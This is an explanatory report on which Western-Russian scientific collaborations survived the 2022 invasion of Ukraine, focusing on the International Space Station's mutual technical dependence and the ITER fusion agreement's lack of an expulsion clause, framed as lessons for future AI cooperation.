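# Scientific cooperation with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine: what survived, what ended, and the lessons for AI cooperation

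## What broke in 2022 and what counts as survival

Scientific cooperation between Russia and Western countries grew quickly after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By the early 2020s it ranged from exchanges between two laboratories to joint work on some of the world's largest research machines. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 threatened nearly all of this work, and within weeks many ministries, funding bodies and universities in Europe and North America had frozen or ended their links with Russian partners. Some of the work continued. Cosmonauts and astronauts still share the International Space Station. Norwegian and Russian scientists still advise jointly on how much cod to catch (Skeie, *Forskere med kvoteråd for nordøstarktisk torsk i 2027*, 2026).

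The 2022 invasion of Ukraine caused a political rupture, a sudden break in relations between states that puts all their joint work in question. It affected many arrangements at once, and because they differed in legal form and degree of dependence, we can compare how they fared. Governments considering technical cooperation on artificial intelligence with a rival would want to know in advance which kinds of arrangement survive such a break. The answer depends partly on what counts as survival.

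### Ties before the invasion

Ten weeks before the invasion, the European Union still expected its scientific relationship with Russia to grow. EEAS's *EU-Russia cooperation in research and innovation* (2021), a summary by the EU's diplomatic service, lists 93 jointly funded projects since 2014, with more than 155 Russian participations. Russian organisations had received €14 million from the EU for this work and more than three times as much from Russian programmes and other sources. Separately, 62 Russian nationals had won grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists.

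Germany had even closer ties with Russia. It was Russia's second-biggest partner in jointly authored papers (Science|Business, *Germany sets out new details of scientific sanctions against Russia*, 2022) and had put about €110 million into more than 300 German-Russian projects over three years (Dickie and Afanasieva, *Ukraine conflict hurts Russian science, as West pulls funding*, 2022). More than 1,100 scientists from Russian institutions took part in experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva (Ambrose, *Ukraine invasion triggers push to cut science ties with Russia*, 2022).

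Most of these ties had already survived one crisis, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. It happened during a joint EU-Russia Year of Science, but the organisers still held more than 170 events that year, according to Internationales Büro's *EU-Russia Year of Science 2014*. In June 2015 Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner, called Russia a welcome partner in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Science|Business' *EU will maintain scientific ties with Russia despite escalating tensions* (2015) covered his speech, but also reported that NASA had cut back its contacts with Russia outside the Space Station and that NATO had shut Russia out of its science programme. In April 2019 the European Parliament backed a new five-year research agreement with Russia, Science|Business reported.

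European scientific cooperation with Russia continued after the annexation of Crimea, though Dickie and Afanasieva are slightly too optimistic in describing it as uninterrupted. Russian participation in Horizon 2020 fell below its level in the previous programme, although a new rule requiring Russian teams to bring their own money may explain the drop. Still, in early 2022 scientists had some reason to expect that politicians would spare them again. Pierre-Bruno Ruffini, an economist at Le Havre and a former science attaché in Moscow, said in 2015 that ties between scientists of hostile countries may suffer but generally keep going. His later article *Science Diplomacy and Scientific Sanctions against Russia* (Krasnyak and Ruffini, 2025), which is critical of the sanctions, divides the century so far into three periods: a rapprochement up to 2014, a period up to 2022 in which economic sanctions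 harmed science indirectly, and a current period in which governments sanction science itself.

### The first weeks and months

Germany moved first, on 25 February, the day after the invasion. In *Solidarity with partners in Ukraine* (2022), the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany recommended an immediate freeze on academic cooperation with Russian state institutions and companies. It also said that German research money should not benefit Russia and that there should be no joint events or new projects. These recommendations were not binding on the Alliance's ten members, which include the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation. The federal research ministry, which had more direct control over its own programmes, halted its cooperation with Russia the same day and froze all current and planned activities, according to a statement in Internationales Büro's *Successful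 projects with the Russian Federation and Belarus* (2022).

Also on 25 February, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a Russian institute it had worked with for a decade to build up research capacity in the country. MIT gave Skoltech notice that it was exercising its right to terminate the programme (MIT, 2022), without first freezing or reviewing it.

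The EU took two steps, five weeks apart. On 1 March the European Parliament called for an immediate block on EU money for research cooperation with Russia, according to a chronology by Goethe University Frankfurt. Mariya Gabriel, the research commissioner, announced the first step on 3 March, and the Commission's press release followed on 4 March, so accounts give either date. The Commission stopped signing contracts with Russian organisations under Horizon Europe (the successor to Horizon 2020), suspended payments under existing contracts and began reviewing all running projects with Russian partners.

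Stopping payments could probably do little on its own. The European Commission's *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022) reports 86 active Horizon 2020 projects involving 78 Russian organisations. Only 29 of those organisations, in 18 projects, had been due any EU money, €12.6 million in all. The other 49 had no EU payments to lose, only their place in the projects, and so far the Commission was only reviewing their participation.

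The EU cut off research funding to Russian public bodies on 8 April 2022, the day member states agreed a fifth package of sanctions. Evidence of mass killings in towns near Kyiv had just come out. Commissioner Gabriel told her staff to terminate the running grant agreements with these bodies, as Science|Business reported in *EU commissioner announces new research sanctions for Russia* (2022). The legal basis was a clause that bans support under EU and national programmes for any body in Russia with more than 50 per cent public ownership or public control. *Informal COMPET Prague Lunch Debate*, a discussion paper for EU ministers, quotes the clause and reports that 117 Russian participations in Horizon 2020 were terminated. A separate amendment to the Horizon Europe work programme also excluded private Russian organisations from new contracts, with case-by-case exceptions. Individual Russians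 could still apply for European Research Council grants and Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, after a check against the sanctions list.

Britain acted between the EU's two steps. On 27 March its science minister, George Freeman, suspended publicly funded collaborations with Russian universities and with companies of strategic benefit to the Russian state, as he set out in *2022 Statement on Support for Ukrainian Researchers*.

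The United States took far longer. A month into the war, the White House science office knew of no cancelled federal grants, and the State Department declined to tell Ambrose what the policy was. The White House published its policy on 11 June, fifteen weeks after the invasion, in *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022). The government would "wind down" research ties with institutions affiliated with the Russian state and with their employees. Projects begun or funded before the invasion could finish, but agencies would start no new ones in the affected fields. Universities and other non-government bodies could decide for themselves.

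Washington also had less to cut. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research, said it generally did not fund Russian institutions directly and had only a "handful" of grants with a Russian subcontractor (Ambrose, *US Restricts Science Collaborations with Russia*, 2022). The guidance let the United States keep working with the Russian government where international law required it, an exception that mattered a good deal later. Asked for an example, the White House science office pointed to ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, whose members cannot expel one another.

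### How sanctions obstruct research

The US government left scientific exchanges out of its sanctions in early 2022, but its measures still hit Russian laboratories. Research depends on money, equipment and people crossing borders, and a measure aimed at banks or arms factories can stop any of these.

Payments failed early. *Russia-West scientific collaboration a casualty of Ukraine war* (Collen, 2022) describes a neuroscientist in France, identified only as Boris, who by March 2022 had spent ten years on a research centre in Russia that sent students to laboratories across Europe. Nobody had officially cancelled it, but financial sanctions left doctoral students in Russia unable to pay for their work, and "everything is blocked", he said. In another case, a Max Planck institute froze the funds that paid staff and maintained instruments at the Northeast Science Station in Siberia, which had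 continuously recorded thawing permafrost and methane release since 2013. The Russian staff tried to keep the station running, but the Max Planck Society expected a gap in the record.

Getting equipment into Russia was a second obstacle. After the invasion, the United States extended its export controls to semiconductors, telecommunications equipment, lasers, sensors and other goods. The controls were meant to weaken Russian industry, but physicists and biologists buy the same components. Several large makers of scientific equipment stopped some deliveries to Russia, at least partly because of the new rules, according to Ambrose. An American project to improve permafrost monitoring in Russia held back the instruments it had planned to send that year. Neutron detectors for a planned reactor near St Petersburg went to a facility in Lund, Sweden, instead. Russian researchers also lost access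 to most foreign databases, digital libraries and scientific cloud systems from March 2022 on, The Moscow Times (2024) reported, citing the Russian science ministry.

The invasion also disrupted travel. Western teams cancelled field trips, the International Congress of Mathematicians dropped its plan to meet in St Petersburg in July 2022, and the German research ministry stopped awarding new fellowships for Germans to work at Russian institutions. Two years later, Russian scientists told The Moscow Times that visas, conferences and international payments were still among their most common problems.

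A lawful project can therefore stall because a bank refuses a transfer or a supplier does not want the risk. This is why some projects need a sanctions exemption, a legal clause that permits otherwise banned dealings for a named purpose. Even an exemption does not require a bank or manufacturer to take part.

### Suspension, termination and two kinds of survival

Officials and journalists used "freeze", "halt", "suspend" and "cut" almost interchangeably in 2022, but suspension and termination are very different in law. A suspension halts activities or rights but leaves the underlying agreement in force, while a termination ends the agreement by notice, expiry or joint decision. Germany suspended the "roadmap" for research cooperation that it had agreed with Russia in 2018. MIT terminated its agreement by notice, and CERN announced in June 2022 that it would let its agreement with Russia expire.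 Partners can lift a suspension with a single decision, but after a termination they have to negotiate again from the start. A suspension can also become a termination, as happened to the Russian participants in Horizon 2020 within five weeks.

Survival also has two meanings. Cooperation survives in practice if the partners still exchange people, data, parts or decisions, and on paper if the agreement or membership remains in force but little or no joint work takes place. Boris's centre, which was blocked but never cancelled, was a small example of survival on paper.

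It also matters who is cooperating. The German ministry's freeze covered arrangements with very different legal bases, and its guidelines of 17 March 2022, BMBF's *Sprachregelung zur weiteren Zusammenarbeit mit Russland und Belarus* (2022), treated them differently. The ministry ruled out new projects with the Russian government and state-funded institutions. It asked German universities and institutes to suspend their own agreements with Russian partners, but left the final decision to them, citing academic freedom. Russian researchers and students already in Germany on individual funding could stay. Treaty obligations, including those to two large research facilities in Germany, remained binding. Where Germany could not exclude Russia, as in the G20, or did not want to, as in nuclear safety, the ministry would cooperate at the lowest possible level.

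Whether research cooperation between the EU and Russia survived 2022 depends on whether one looks at governments, institutes or individuals. Between governments it survived for a time on paper, since neither side had denounced the science agreement of 2000, renewed in 2019, according to Krasnyak and Ruffini. That renewal was for five years, so the absence of a denunciation does not prove that the agreement is still in force. Cooperation between institutes mostly did not survive, given the 117 terminated participations and the bar on new contracts. Cooperation between individuals did. They could still apply for some EU grants, and around 40 per cent of Russian papers continued to have a foreign co-author, according to Times Higher Education's *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*.

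### Where the main cases stood in December 2026

Three of the best-known cases have new evidence from recent months. In July the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, announced an agreement with the United States to run the Space Station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). In November NASA confirmed that the two agencies would keep exchanging crew seats until 2030, according to Галкин's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026). Norway and Russia agreed their 2027 fishing quotas in October, according to Bye's *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* (2026). Russia was still supplying components to ITER in December, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). The other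 five entries rest on older decisions, dated in the table.

| Case | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Survives in practice, with operations agreed through 2030 | November 2026 |
| ITER fusion reactor | Survives in practice, with Russia as a member and supplier | December 2026 |
| CERN with Russia | Terminated by expiry | Late 2024 |
| CERN with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow | Agreement still in force | 2024 |
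| Arctic Council, the forum of the eight Arctic states | Survives at a reduced level, with Russia as a member | 2024 |
| Norwegian-Russian fisheries science | Survives in practice | October 2026 |
| ExoMars, the European-Russian Mars mission | Terminated as a joint mission | 2022 |
| European XFEL and FAIR, the research facilities in Germany | Joint work with Russian institutes suspended | March 2022 |

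## Mutual technical dependence: the International Space Station

American and Russian crews have lived together on the International Space Station since November 2000, and the invasion of Ukraine did not interrupt this. The usual explanation is that neither country can run the station without the other. In this mutual technical dependence, each partner supplies a function that the other needs and cannot soon replace. If a partner could buy that function elsewhere within a few months, it could end the cooperation and still run the station.

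NASA, Roscosmos and the space agencies of Europe, Japan and Canada run the station together. Roscosmos controls the Russian segment from Moscow, and NASA controls the US segment from Houston. The US segment includes the European, Japanese and Canadian hardware.

### Who supplies what

The station orbits about 415 kilometres up, where a trace of atmosphere slows it down and gradually lowers its orbit. Engines have to push it back up at intervals, a manoeuvre called a reboost. Russia provides the propulsion for this, according to NASA's *The International Space Station*, a question-and-answer page last updated in July 2024. The engines are on the Russian segment and on Progress, Russia's uncrewed cargo ship, and they also move the station out of the way of space debris.

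The United States and Russia both help control the station's attitude, the direction in which it points. American gyroscopes normally hold the station steady without using propellant. According to Smithsonian Magazine, these are steel flywheels of about 100 kilograms each that spin 6,600 times a minute. They can absorb only a limited amount of disturbance, and when they reach that limit, Russian thrusters have to fire to recover control. The thrusters also take over when a spacecraft docks.

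| Function | Main supplier | Likely effect if the supplier stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reboost and avoiding debris | Russia | The station re-enters the atmosphere within roughly one to two years |
| Attitude control on ordinary days | United States | Russian thrusters have to do it and burn scarce propellant |
| Attitude control during dockings and when the gyroscopes reach their limits | Russia | The station can lose control of its direction |
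| Extra electricity for the Russian segment | United States | The Russian segment runs short of power |
| Near-continuous communication with the ground | United States | Russian links remain, with more gaps |
| Oxygen and removal of carbon dioxide | Both | The station supports a smaller crew and has no backup |

The crews depend on each other too. Neither agency trains its people to run the other's segment without help. If something breaks in the American segment, only American astronauts know the full response, which may include a spacewalk. The same is true of cosmonauts in the Russian segment.

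The two countries could not simply separate their segments of the station either. It was not designed to be taken apart, and the segments share software and many internal and external connections.

This mutual dependence is uneven. Russia could probably do the American job of steadying the station for a while, though badly and using a lot of propellant. The United States had almost no way to do the Russian job in early 2022. Without reboosts, the station would fall back to Earth in one to two years, depending on how active the Sun is, according to NASA's *The International Space Station Transition Plan*. The station weighs about 430 tonnes, and large pieces would survive reentry.

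NASA wanted to keep the partnership, so it had a motive to stress how inseparable the station's two halves are. But its independent inspector general agrees on the main point. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) describes the station's propulsion as reliant on Russian capabilities.

### A treaty that is easy to leave

The station's legal basis is the Intergovernmental Agreement of 29 January 1998, which does surprisingly little to keep the partners in the project. It took effect between the United States and Russia on 27 March 2001, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. The full English text is in *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), published in Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series.

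Article 28 of the station's intergovernmental agreement lets any partner state withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, on one year's written notice to the US government. The partners must then "endeavour" to agree on the terms of departure, but the state can leave even if they fail. Only Canada has a duty to help the station continue without it. If Canada withdraws, it must ensure that the United States can use and operate the Canadian elements, and supply the drawings, software and spare parts needed to do so. Russia has no such duty, although its engines keep the station in orbit. Under Articles 5 and 6, each partner owns and controls the modules it supplies.

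Replacing what Russia provides would take much longer than a year. NASA later allowed five and a half years to develop a spacecraft that would take over just one Russian function, the final push out of orbit. The agreement originally provided for a backup, as its annex lists both Europe and Russia as suppliers of reboosts, but Europe launched its last cargo ship able to perform them in 2014.

The agreement has no expulsion clause, so the other partners could not have voted Russia out in 2022. But an American export ban could have stopped the exchange of parts and data without breaching the agreement, because Article 19 obliges the partners to share necessary technical data and goods only where this would not break their national laws. Cooperation on the station therefore depended on US sanctions allowing it. NASA said in February 2022 that the new measures would "continue to allow U.S.-Russia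 civil space cooperation", as TweakTown reported.

Under Article 15, the partners are to keep payments between them to a minimum and barter services where they can. This probably helped the partnership a good deal after the invasion. Blocked bank transfers crippled many smaller projects, but the station partners trade seats, electricity and propellant, so they had fewer transfers that could be blocked.

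### From threats to renewals

On 24 February 2022 President Biden announced sanctions that would also hit the Russian space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, answered on Twitter with a threat based on Russia's control of the station's engines. If the United States blocked cooperation, he asked, "who will save the ISS from uncontrolled deorbiting", in DW's translation. He also claimed, wrongly, that the station does not fly over Russia, so the risk was all on the other side. The station's path reaches 51.6 degrees north, and a long strip of southern Russia, including Volgograd and Vladivostok, lies south of that latitude.

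On 2 April Rogozin went further, according to *Rogozin Again Calls for Lifting Sanctions to Preserve ISS Partnership* (2022) on the news site SpacePolicyOnline. He said normal relations on the station were possible only after the "complete and unconditional lifting" of sanctions, and that Roscosmos would soon propose to the Russian leadership when to end cooperation. The United States did not lift the sanctions, and the station kept operating.

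In July 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement to fly Russian cosmonauts on American spacecraft and American astronauts on Russian ones, without payment. The Kremlin replaced Rogozin with Yuri Borisov, a former deputy prime minister, the day the agencies announced the agreement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Borisov Clarifies Russia's Space Station Plans* (2022).

The two countries exchange crew members because they divide the station's functions between them. If each country flew only its own people, a grounded rocket or a damaged capsule could leave one segment with nobody aboard who knew how to run it. Mixed crews keep at least one American and one Russian on the station when either country's spacecraft is out of service.

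Later that month Borisov told President Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". Many Western reports took this to mean 2025. Borisov then explained that he had said "not from 2024, but after 2024", which he called a big difference in Russian. A senior NASA official said that Roscosmos had not given the notice that the 1998 agreement requires, according to The New Daily (2022). Pavel Luzin, who writes on Russian space policy, noted in *Half-hearted withdrawal from the International Space Station* that Borisov had also promised to meet every commitment to the other partners.

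The war may not have been the main reason for the plan to leave. TASS's *Russia's decision to quit ISS project after 2024 made long ago* reports that Borisov had complained about the station's condition in April 2021, ten months before the invasion, and had suggested that Russia might build its own. Interfax's *Russia to build own space station* reports that he told Putin in their meeting that Russia would have begun to deploy a national station by the time it left, so the departure date depended on a replacement that did not yet exist.

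The end date has since moved several times. In 2023 Russia committed to the station through 2028, while the other partners committed through 2030. In August 2025 Dmitry Bakanov, who now heads Roscosmos, still gave 2028 as the agreed end of operations. In July 2026 he announced the extension through 2030, on the day a Soyuz carried two cosmonauts and an American to the station. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had travelled to Baikonur in Kazakhstan to watch the launch and met Russia's first deputy prime minister there, The Moscow Times reported.

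The seat exchange has also lasted, though the agencies do not plan it far ahead. NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel, said in August 2026 that they usually settle flights a year to eighteen months in advance, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美航空航天局计划将与俄航天集团的交叉飞行协议延长一年至一年半* (2026). When NASA confirmed the renewal in November, its spokesman Joshua Finch justified it by saying that mixed flights keep people on board who are trained for critical maintenance and spacewalks (Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026)).

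### Bringing the station down

The partners also need each other to end the project safely. US government rules require a controlled re-entry when falling debris would pose more than a 1-in-10,000 risk to the public. The station is far too large to meet that limit in an uncontrolled re-entry, so it must be steered into an empty part of the ocean.

Russia was originally going to deorbit the station with three Progress ships. The partner agencies studied this plan and found that it would not give enough control, so NASA decided to buy a US deorbit vehicle, a modified SpaceX Dragon capsule with much more propulsion. In June 2024, NASA awarded SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million, not including the launch.

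NASA OIG found two weaknesses in this plan three months later. The inspector general called its schedule of five and a half years unrealistic, because NASA's major spaceflight programmes had taken about eight and a half years on average from contract to first flight. Even with the American vehicle, the plan also relied on Russian engines to hold the station's attitude and altitude until the last manoeuvre in 2031, but Russia had committed only to 2028. Without a Russian commitment, the auditors wrote, the ability to carry out a controlled deorbit was "unclear".

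NASA and Roscosmos wrote a plan in 2016 for an early, unplanned deorbit of the station. They revised it in 2023 but still did not settle who would provide the propellant. In July 2024, more than two years into the war, they signed an agreement that divided the roles between them. They were also negotiating deliveries of Russian propellant through 2028, including a reserve for an emergency.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, returned to the subject in June 2026. GAO (2026) sets out the sequence that NASA now plans:

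1. From early or mid-2028, atmospheric drag and manoeuvres by the Russian segment lower the station's orbit.
2. In mid-2029 the US deorbit vehicle launches and docks.
3. At the end of 2030 or early in 2031, after the last crew has left, the vehicle fires its engines and pushes the station into a remote part of the ocean.

NASA officials told the auditors that all the international partners had by then confirmed they would support the station until its retirement in 2030. But NASA and Roscosmos were still working out how much operational support Russia would give through retirement and deorbit. The July announcement brought some progress, since the Russian deputy prime minister's office said the two countries had worked out a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030.

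The dates could still slip. NASA has to decide in 2027 whether to launch the deorbit vehicle on schedule or keep the station operating. Bakanov said in October 2026 that the station might come down in 2031 or 2032. Any extension would prolong the need for Russian engines.

### Reducing the need for Russia

Since 2022, the United States has made itself only partly independent of Russia on the station. Its first substitute for Russian propulsion was Cygnus, a cargo ship built by the American company Northrop Grumman. A Cygnus had arrived days before the invasion to perform the ship's first operational reboost, a maneuver that raises the station's orbit. NASA considers Cygnus a limited substitute because it carries too little propellant to keep the station up for long, and the Russian segment has to control the station's orientation while Cygnus fires its engine.

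Cygnus also depended on Russia. It usually flew on Northrop Grumman's Antares rocket, which used Russian and Ukrainian hardware that is no longer available. The company had to buy launches from its competitor SpaceX, as SpacePolicyOnline explained in *NASA IG Worries About Lack of Redundancy for ISS Operations* (2024). The station therefore lost a supply line that relied on Russian hardware, but a commercial rocket replaced it fairly quickly.

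SpaceX's Dragon made a short test reboost of the station in November 2024, and in late 2025 a Dragon with extra engines and propellant in its trunk carried out a series of reboosts. An American ship can therefore do part of the routine reboosting, but the station still needs its permanent Russian thrusters to be ready whenever the gyroscopes reach their limits.

The deorbit vehicle is the most expensive step. An earlier version of NASA's question-and-answer page, quoted in Universe Today's *Wondering how Dependant ISS is on Russia?*, listed the eventual deorbit as a job for the Russian segment and Progress. By 2024 NASA had given the final manoeuvre to an American vehicle, and the government's estimate of the cost had risen from about $1 billion to $1.5 billion. This is a rough measure of how strong the dependence was. A rich country with the world's most active launch industry needs at least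 five years and perhaps a billion dollars or more to replace one Russian function, and it would need Russian help during those five years.

NASA had other reasons to buy the vehicle, however. Progress ships could not have done the job safely even if relations had been excellent.

### The air leaks

The worst recent strain between the two agencies came from an air leak unrelated to the war. A small tunnel in the Russian segment, which connects the service module to a docking port, has been leaking since 2019. Investigators have focused on its welds but have not found the root cause.

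In 2024 the leak grew, and NASA raised it to the highest level in its risk system. Roscosmos was confident that it could close the hatch to the tunnel before the leak became untenable, but NASA OIG found that the two agencies had not agreed on what leak rate would count as untenable. Closing the hatch permanently would leave the station with one fewer cargo port and increase its propellant use. For now, the Russians open the tunnel hatch only to reach a docked Progress, and while it is open the crew close the hatch between the Russian and American segments.

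NASA told a congressional committee in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they later returned. In June, NASA sent five of the seven crew members to shelter in a docked Dragon while the other two prepared for major repairs in the tunnel. Russia then decided against the repairs and used sealant again. SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next* (2026) quotes Susan Helms, a former astronaut who chairs NASA's safety advisory panel, as calling the leaks "one of the most significant safety risks of the program".

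Three Americans, a European and a Russian were in the Dragon. One of the Americans had flown to the station on a Soyuz, and the Russian was a member of NASA's Crew-12. After four years of war, the crew was still grouped more by task and spacecraft than by nationality.

Still, the episode shows a drawback of mutual dependence. NASA's astronauts share the station's air with the cosmonauts, but the leaking tunnel belongs to Russia, and NASA cannot order a repair under the 1998 agreement. It can only consult, take precautions and send its astronauts to the spacecraft that serves as their lifeboat. Partners who could separate might well have done so over a dispute like this, but NASA and Russia announced the following month that they would extend their partnership.

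### Did dependence hold the partners together?

Mutual dependence best explains why cooperation on the station survived the first months of 2022. Rogozin had a motive to end it and repeatedly threatened to, but he could not do so without endangering his own cosmonauts and wrecking the Russian segment along with the American one. The United States was cutting other technical ties with Russia but could not safely cut this one. NASA had already exempted the station when it cut other contacts in 2014. If goodwill between the space agencies had been the cause, more of their other work would probably have survived.

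Crew safety, often given as a separate explanation, is hard to distinguish from dependence because the crews are at risk when one side stops doing its part. In December 2022 a Soyuz docked at the station lost its coolant, which left two cosmonauts and an American without a safe way home. NASA, Roscosmos and SpaceX worked on the problem together. SpaceX studied whether a Dragon could carry extra people in an emergency, and Roscosmos sent up an empty Soyuz as a replacement. The damaged Soyuz landed without a crew in March 2023, and the three men came home in September after more than a year in space. The inspector general judged the coordination "consistent and effective", although political relations were very bad that winter.

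Prestige is a more serious rival explanation. By 2022 NASA had spent about $118 billion on the station and its predecessor design, and it had no other place to keep astronauts in orbit. Members of Congress from both parties did not want China, which has its own station, to be the only country with people in orbit. Russia had no other destination for its cosmonauts either. Both governments thus had reason to keep the station even if they disliked the partnership.

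Technical dependence may not fully explain why the partnership lasted. From 2011 to 2020 NASA had no spacecraft of its own for crews and bought seats on Soyuz at rising prices. SpaceX's Crew Dragon ended that dependence two years before the invasion. The agencies then began exchanging seats and extended the partnership to 2030, even as Dragon took over some of the reboosts. If need alone had held the partners together, their cooperation should have weakened as American substitutes arrived. The substitutes were partial, so need could still explain the result, but the evidence suggests that later renewals owed more to both sides wanting to keep people in orbit and having nowhere else to send them.

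Dependence and prestige probably worked together to keep the partnership going. Dependence discourages a partner from leaving only if that partner still values what it would lose. The European Space Agency, also a station partner, ended its cooperation with Russia on a joint Mars mission in 2022, even though the mission relied heavily on Russian hardware. That mission had not launched and had no crew. On the station, dependence ruled out a sudden break, and by the time either side could have planned an orderly one, both had decided they would rather stay.

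### No successor

The station also had an advantage in 2022 because the partners had already built it. Russia had docked its most recent module three months before the invasion. The White House guidance of June 2022 ruled out new projects in the affected fields, but the station needed no new construction project to continue. Article 14 of the 1998 agreement also expressly lets each partner stay out of any addition to the station.

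NASA and Roscosmos have since signed new agreements on crew seats and on an emergency deorbit, and Russia reports a joint programme for the station's final wind-down. All of these support the existing station. Both governments would probably be much less willing to approve a new joint station during the war, since it would require years of shared design work and exports of sensitive technology before anything flew.

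Neither the United States nor Russia is planning a joint successor to the International Space Station. NASA wants to rent space on commercial stations, which six American companies were designing in mid-2026, and Russia still intends to build a national station. A bill that a US Senate committee approved in March 2026 would delay the present station's retirement until at least 2032 to avoid a gap between stations.

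The nearest thing to a follow-on project is discussion of common technical standards for the two countries' future stations, which Isaacman said in July 2026 came up in the talks on extending the current one. Such standards might one day let an American ship dock at a Russian station or rescue its crew, but they would not make either country depend on the other to keep its own station in orbit.

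## Membership that partners cannot revoke: the ITER fusion project

Any partner in the Space Station can leave on a year's notice, but in 2022 none of them could have run the station alone. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, could more easily do without Russia, because nobody lives in the reactor and a missing Russian part would cause delay and expense but no deaths. However, the treaty they signed gives them no way to expel a member.

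Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Laboratories have already achieved it, but making it a steady source of power is much harder (Andersen 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). ITER will heat two forms of hydrogen to around 150 million degrees in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak, where magnets hold the hot gas away from the walls.

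The project dates from the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed international work on fusion to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in 1985, according to the European Commission's *Fusion energy and ITER*. Seven members signed the current agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Construction began in 2010.

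### Paying in parts

Europe, as the host, covers about 45.6 per cent of the construction cost, and each of the other six members covers about 9.1 per cent. Members make most of their contributions in kind, as parts or services rather than money, and each has a domestic agency that orders the parts from its own industry.

Russia is responsible for 25 systems, and more than 50 Russian organisations work on them, according to Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). ITER's *Recent milestones in Russia* describes several of the systems in the table.

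| Russian part | What it does | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Poloidal field coil 1 | Ring magnet at the top of the tokamak | Left St Petersburg in November 2022 |
| Busbars, switches and resistors | Feed current to the superconducting magnets and protect them | In series production, with deliveries by road |
| Gyrotrons | Heat the plasma with microwaves | On site in July 2026 |
| First-wall panels, shared with China | Shield the vessel from heat and neutrons | In renewed testing after a change of material |
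| Test stands for port plugs | Check the plugs that seal the vessel's openings | Test facility on site in July 2026 |

A member that contributes parts is harder to replace than one that contributes cash. If Russia had owed only cash, the other members could have covered the gap by paying more, but replacing its parts would require someone else to make them to the same specification. Russia also sent its share mainly as hardware rather than money, which probably helped the cooperation survive, as barter did on the Space Station.

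The first-wall panels are an example of how long such work takes. China and Russia are to make 225 panels for the hottest parts of the wall, and Europe is to make the other 215. The Efremov Institute in St Petersburg built a full-scale prototype with beryllium tiles, which passed its factory tests. ITER then decided to switch from beryllium to tungsten, so the institute had to start a new qualification programme.

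### What the members signed

The full text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) is in the Official Journal of the European Union. Five of the agreement's articles determined what the members could do about Russia in 2022.

Article 24 gives the agreement an initial duration of 35 years, until 2042. The parties can end it sooner only if all of them, including Russia, agree, and they must then allow time and money for shutting the machine down.

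Article 25 covers disputes. The parties first consult each other. If that fails, the chair of the ITER Council, the members' governing body, tries to mediate. The dispute can go to arbitration only if the parties agree, so no court or tribunal can rule on a member's conduct without its consent.

Article 26 allows any party except the host to give notice of withdrawal after ten years, so Russia has been free to leave since 2017. A party that gave notice in March 2022 would have remained a member until the end of the 2023 financial year. It would get no refund and would still owe its whole contribution to construction. If it left once the reactor was running, it would also owe its share of the decommissioning cost.

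Europe had perhaps the strongest political reason of any member to break with Russia, but it cannot expel Russia from ITER. Euratom, as the host, is also the only member with no right to withdraw.

The other parties cannot add an expulsion clause without the consent of the party they want to expel. Under Article 28, any party may propose an amendment, but the Council must recommend it unanimously and every party must ratify it.

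Article 6 protects Russia's work as well as its seat, because the Council can reassign parts from one member to another only with the consent of the members concerned. The Council also needs unanimity to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member. On most other matters, if the members cannot reach a consensus, they hold a vote weighted by contribution.

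The ITER agreement has no expulsion clause. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, the other parties to a treaty may unanimously suspend or end it with a state that has materially breached it. But while Russia violated its obligations to Ukraine, it did not breach the ITER agreement, and it kept delivering parts.

### Where the protection stops

The agreement protects Russia's membership much better than it protects the flow of goods and knowledge. Under Article 20(5), a member may hold back goods or know-how if sending them would break its own export controls or similar laws. The United States or Japan could therefore lawfully refuse to send Russia a component or design that Russia needed to make its own parts. Russia could also ban the export of a finished magnet and cite the same paragraph.

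If enough members did this, Russia would formally remain a member, with its seat, its vote and its debts, but little joint work would take place. The Space Station agreement has a similar gap, and in both cases cooperation in practice depended on what governments put into their sanctions.

Article 1i(2)(c) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2022) exempts intergovernmental cooperation in space programmes and under the ITER agreement from the EU's April 2022 ban on support for Russian public bodies.

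Article 1h separately banned public contracts with Russians. National authorities "may authorise" such contracts for certain purposes, including civil nuclear cooperation in research and development. These contracts therefore need a permit, whereas the exemption in Article 1i applies automatically.

Fusion researchers outside ITER had no such protection. Sanctions disrupted deliveries from a Moscow supplier to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building its own tokamak, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). Europe also shut Russia out of the Euratom research programme, Andersen reports.

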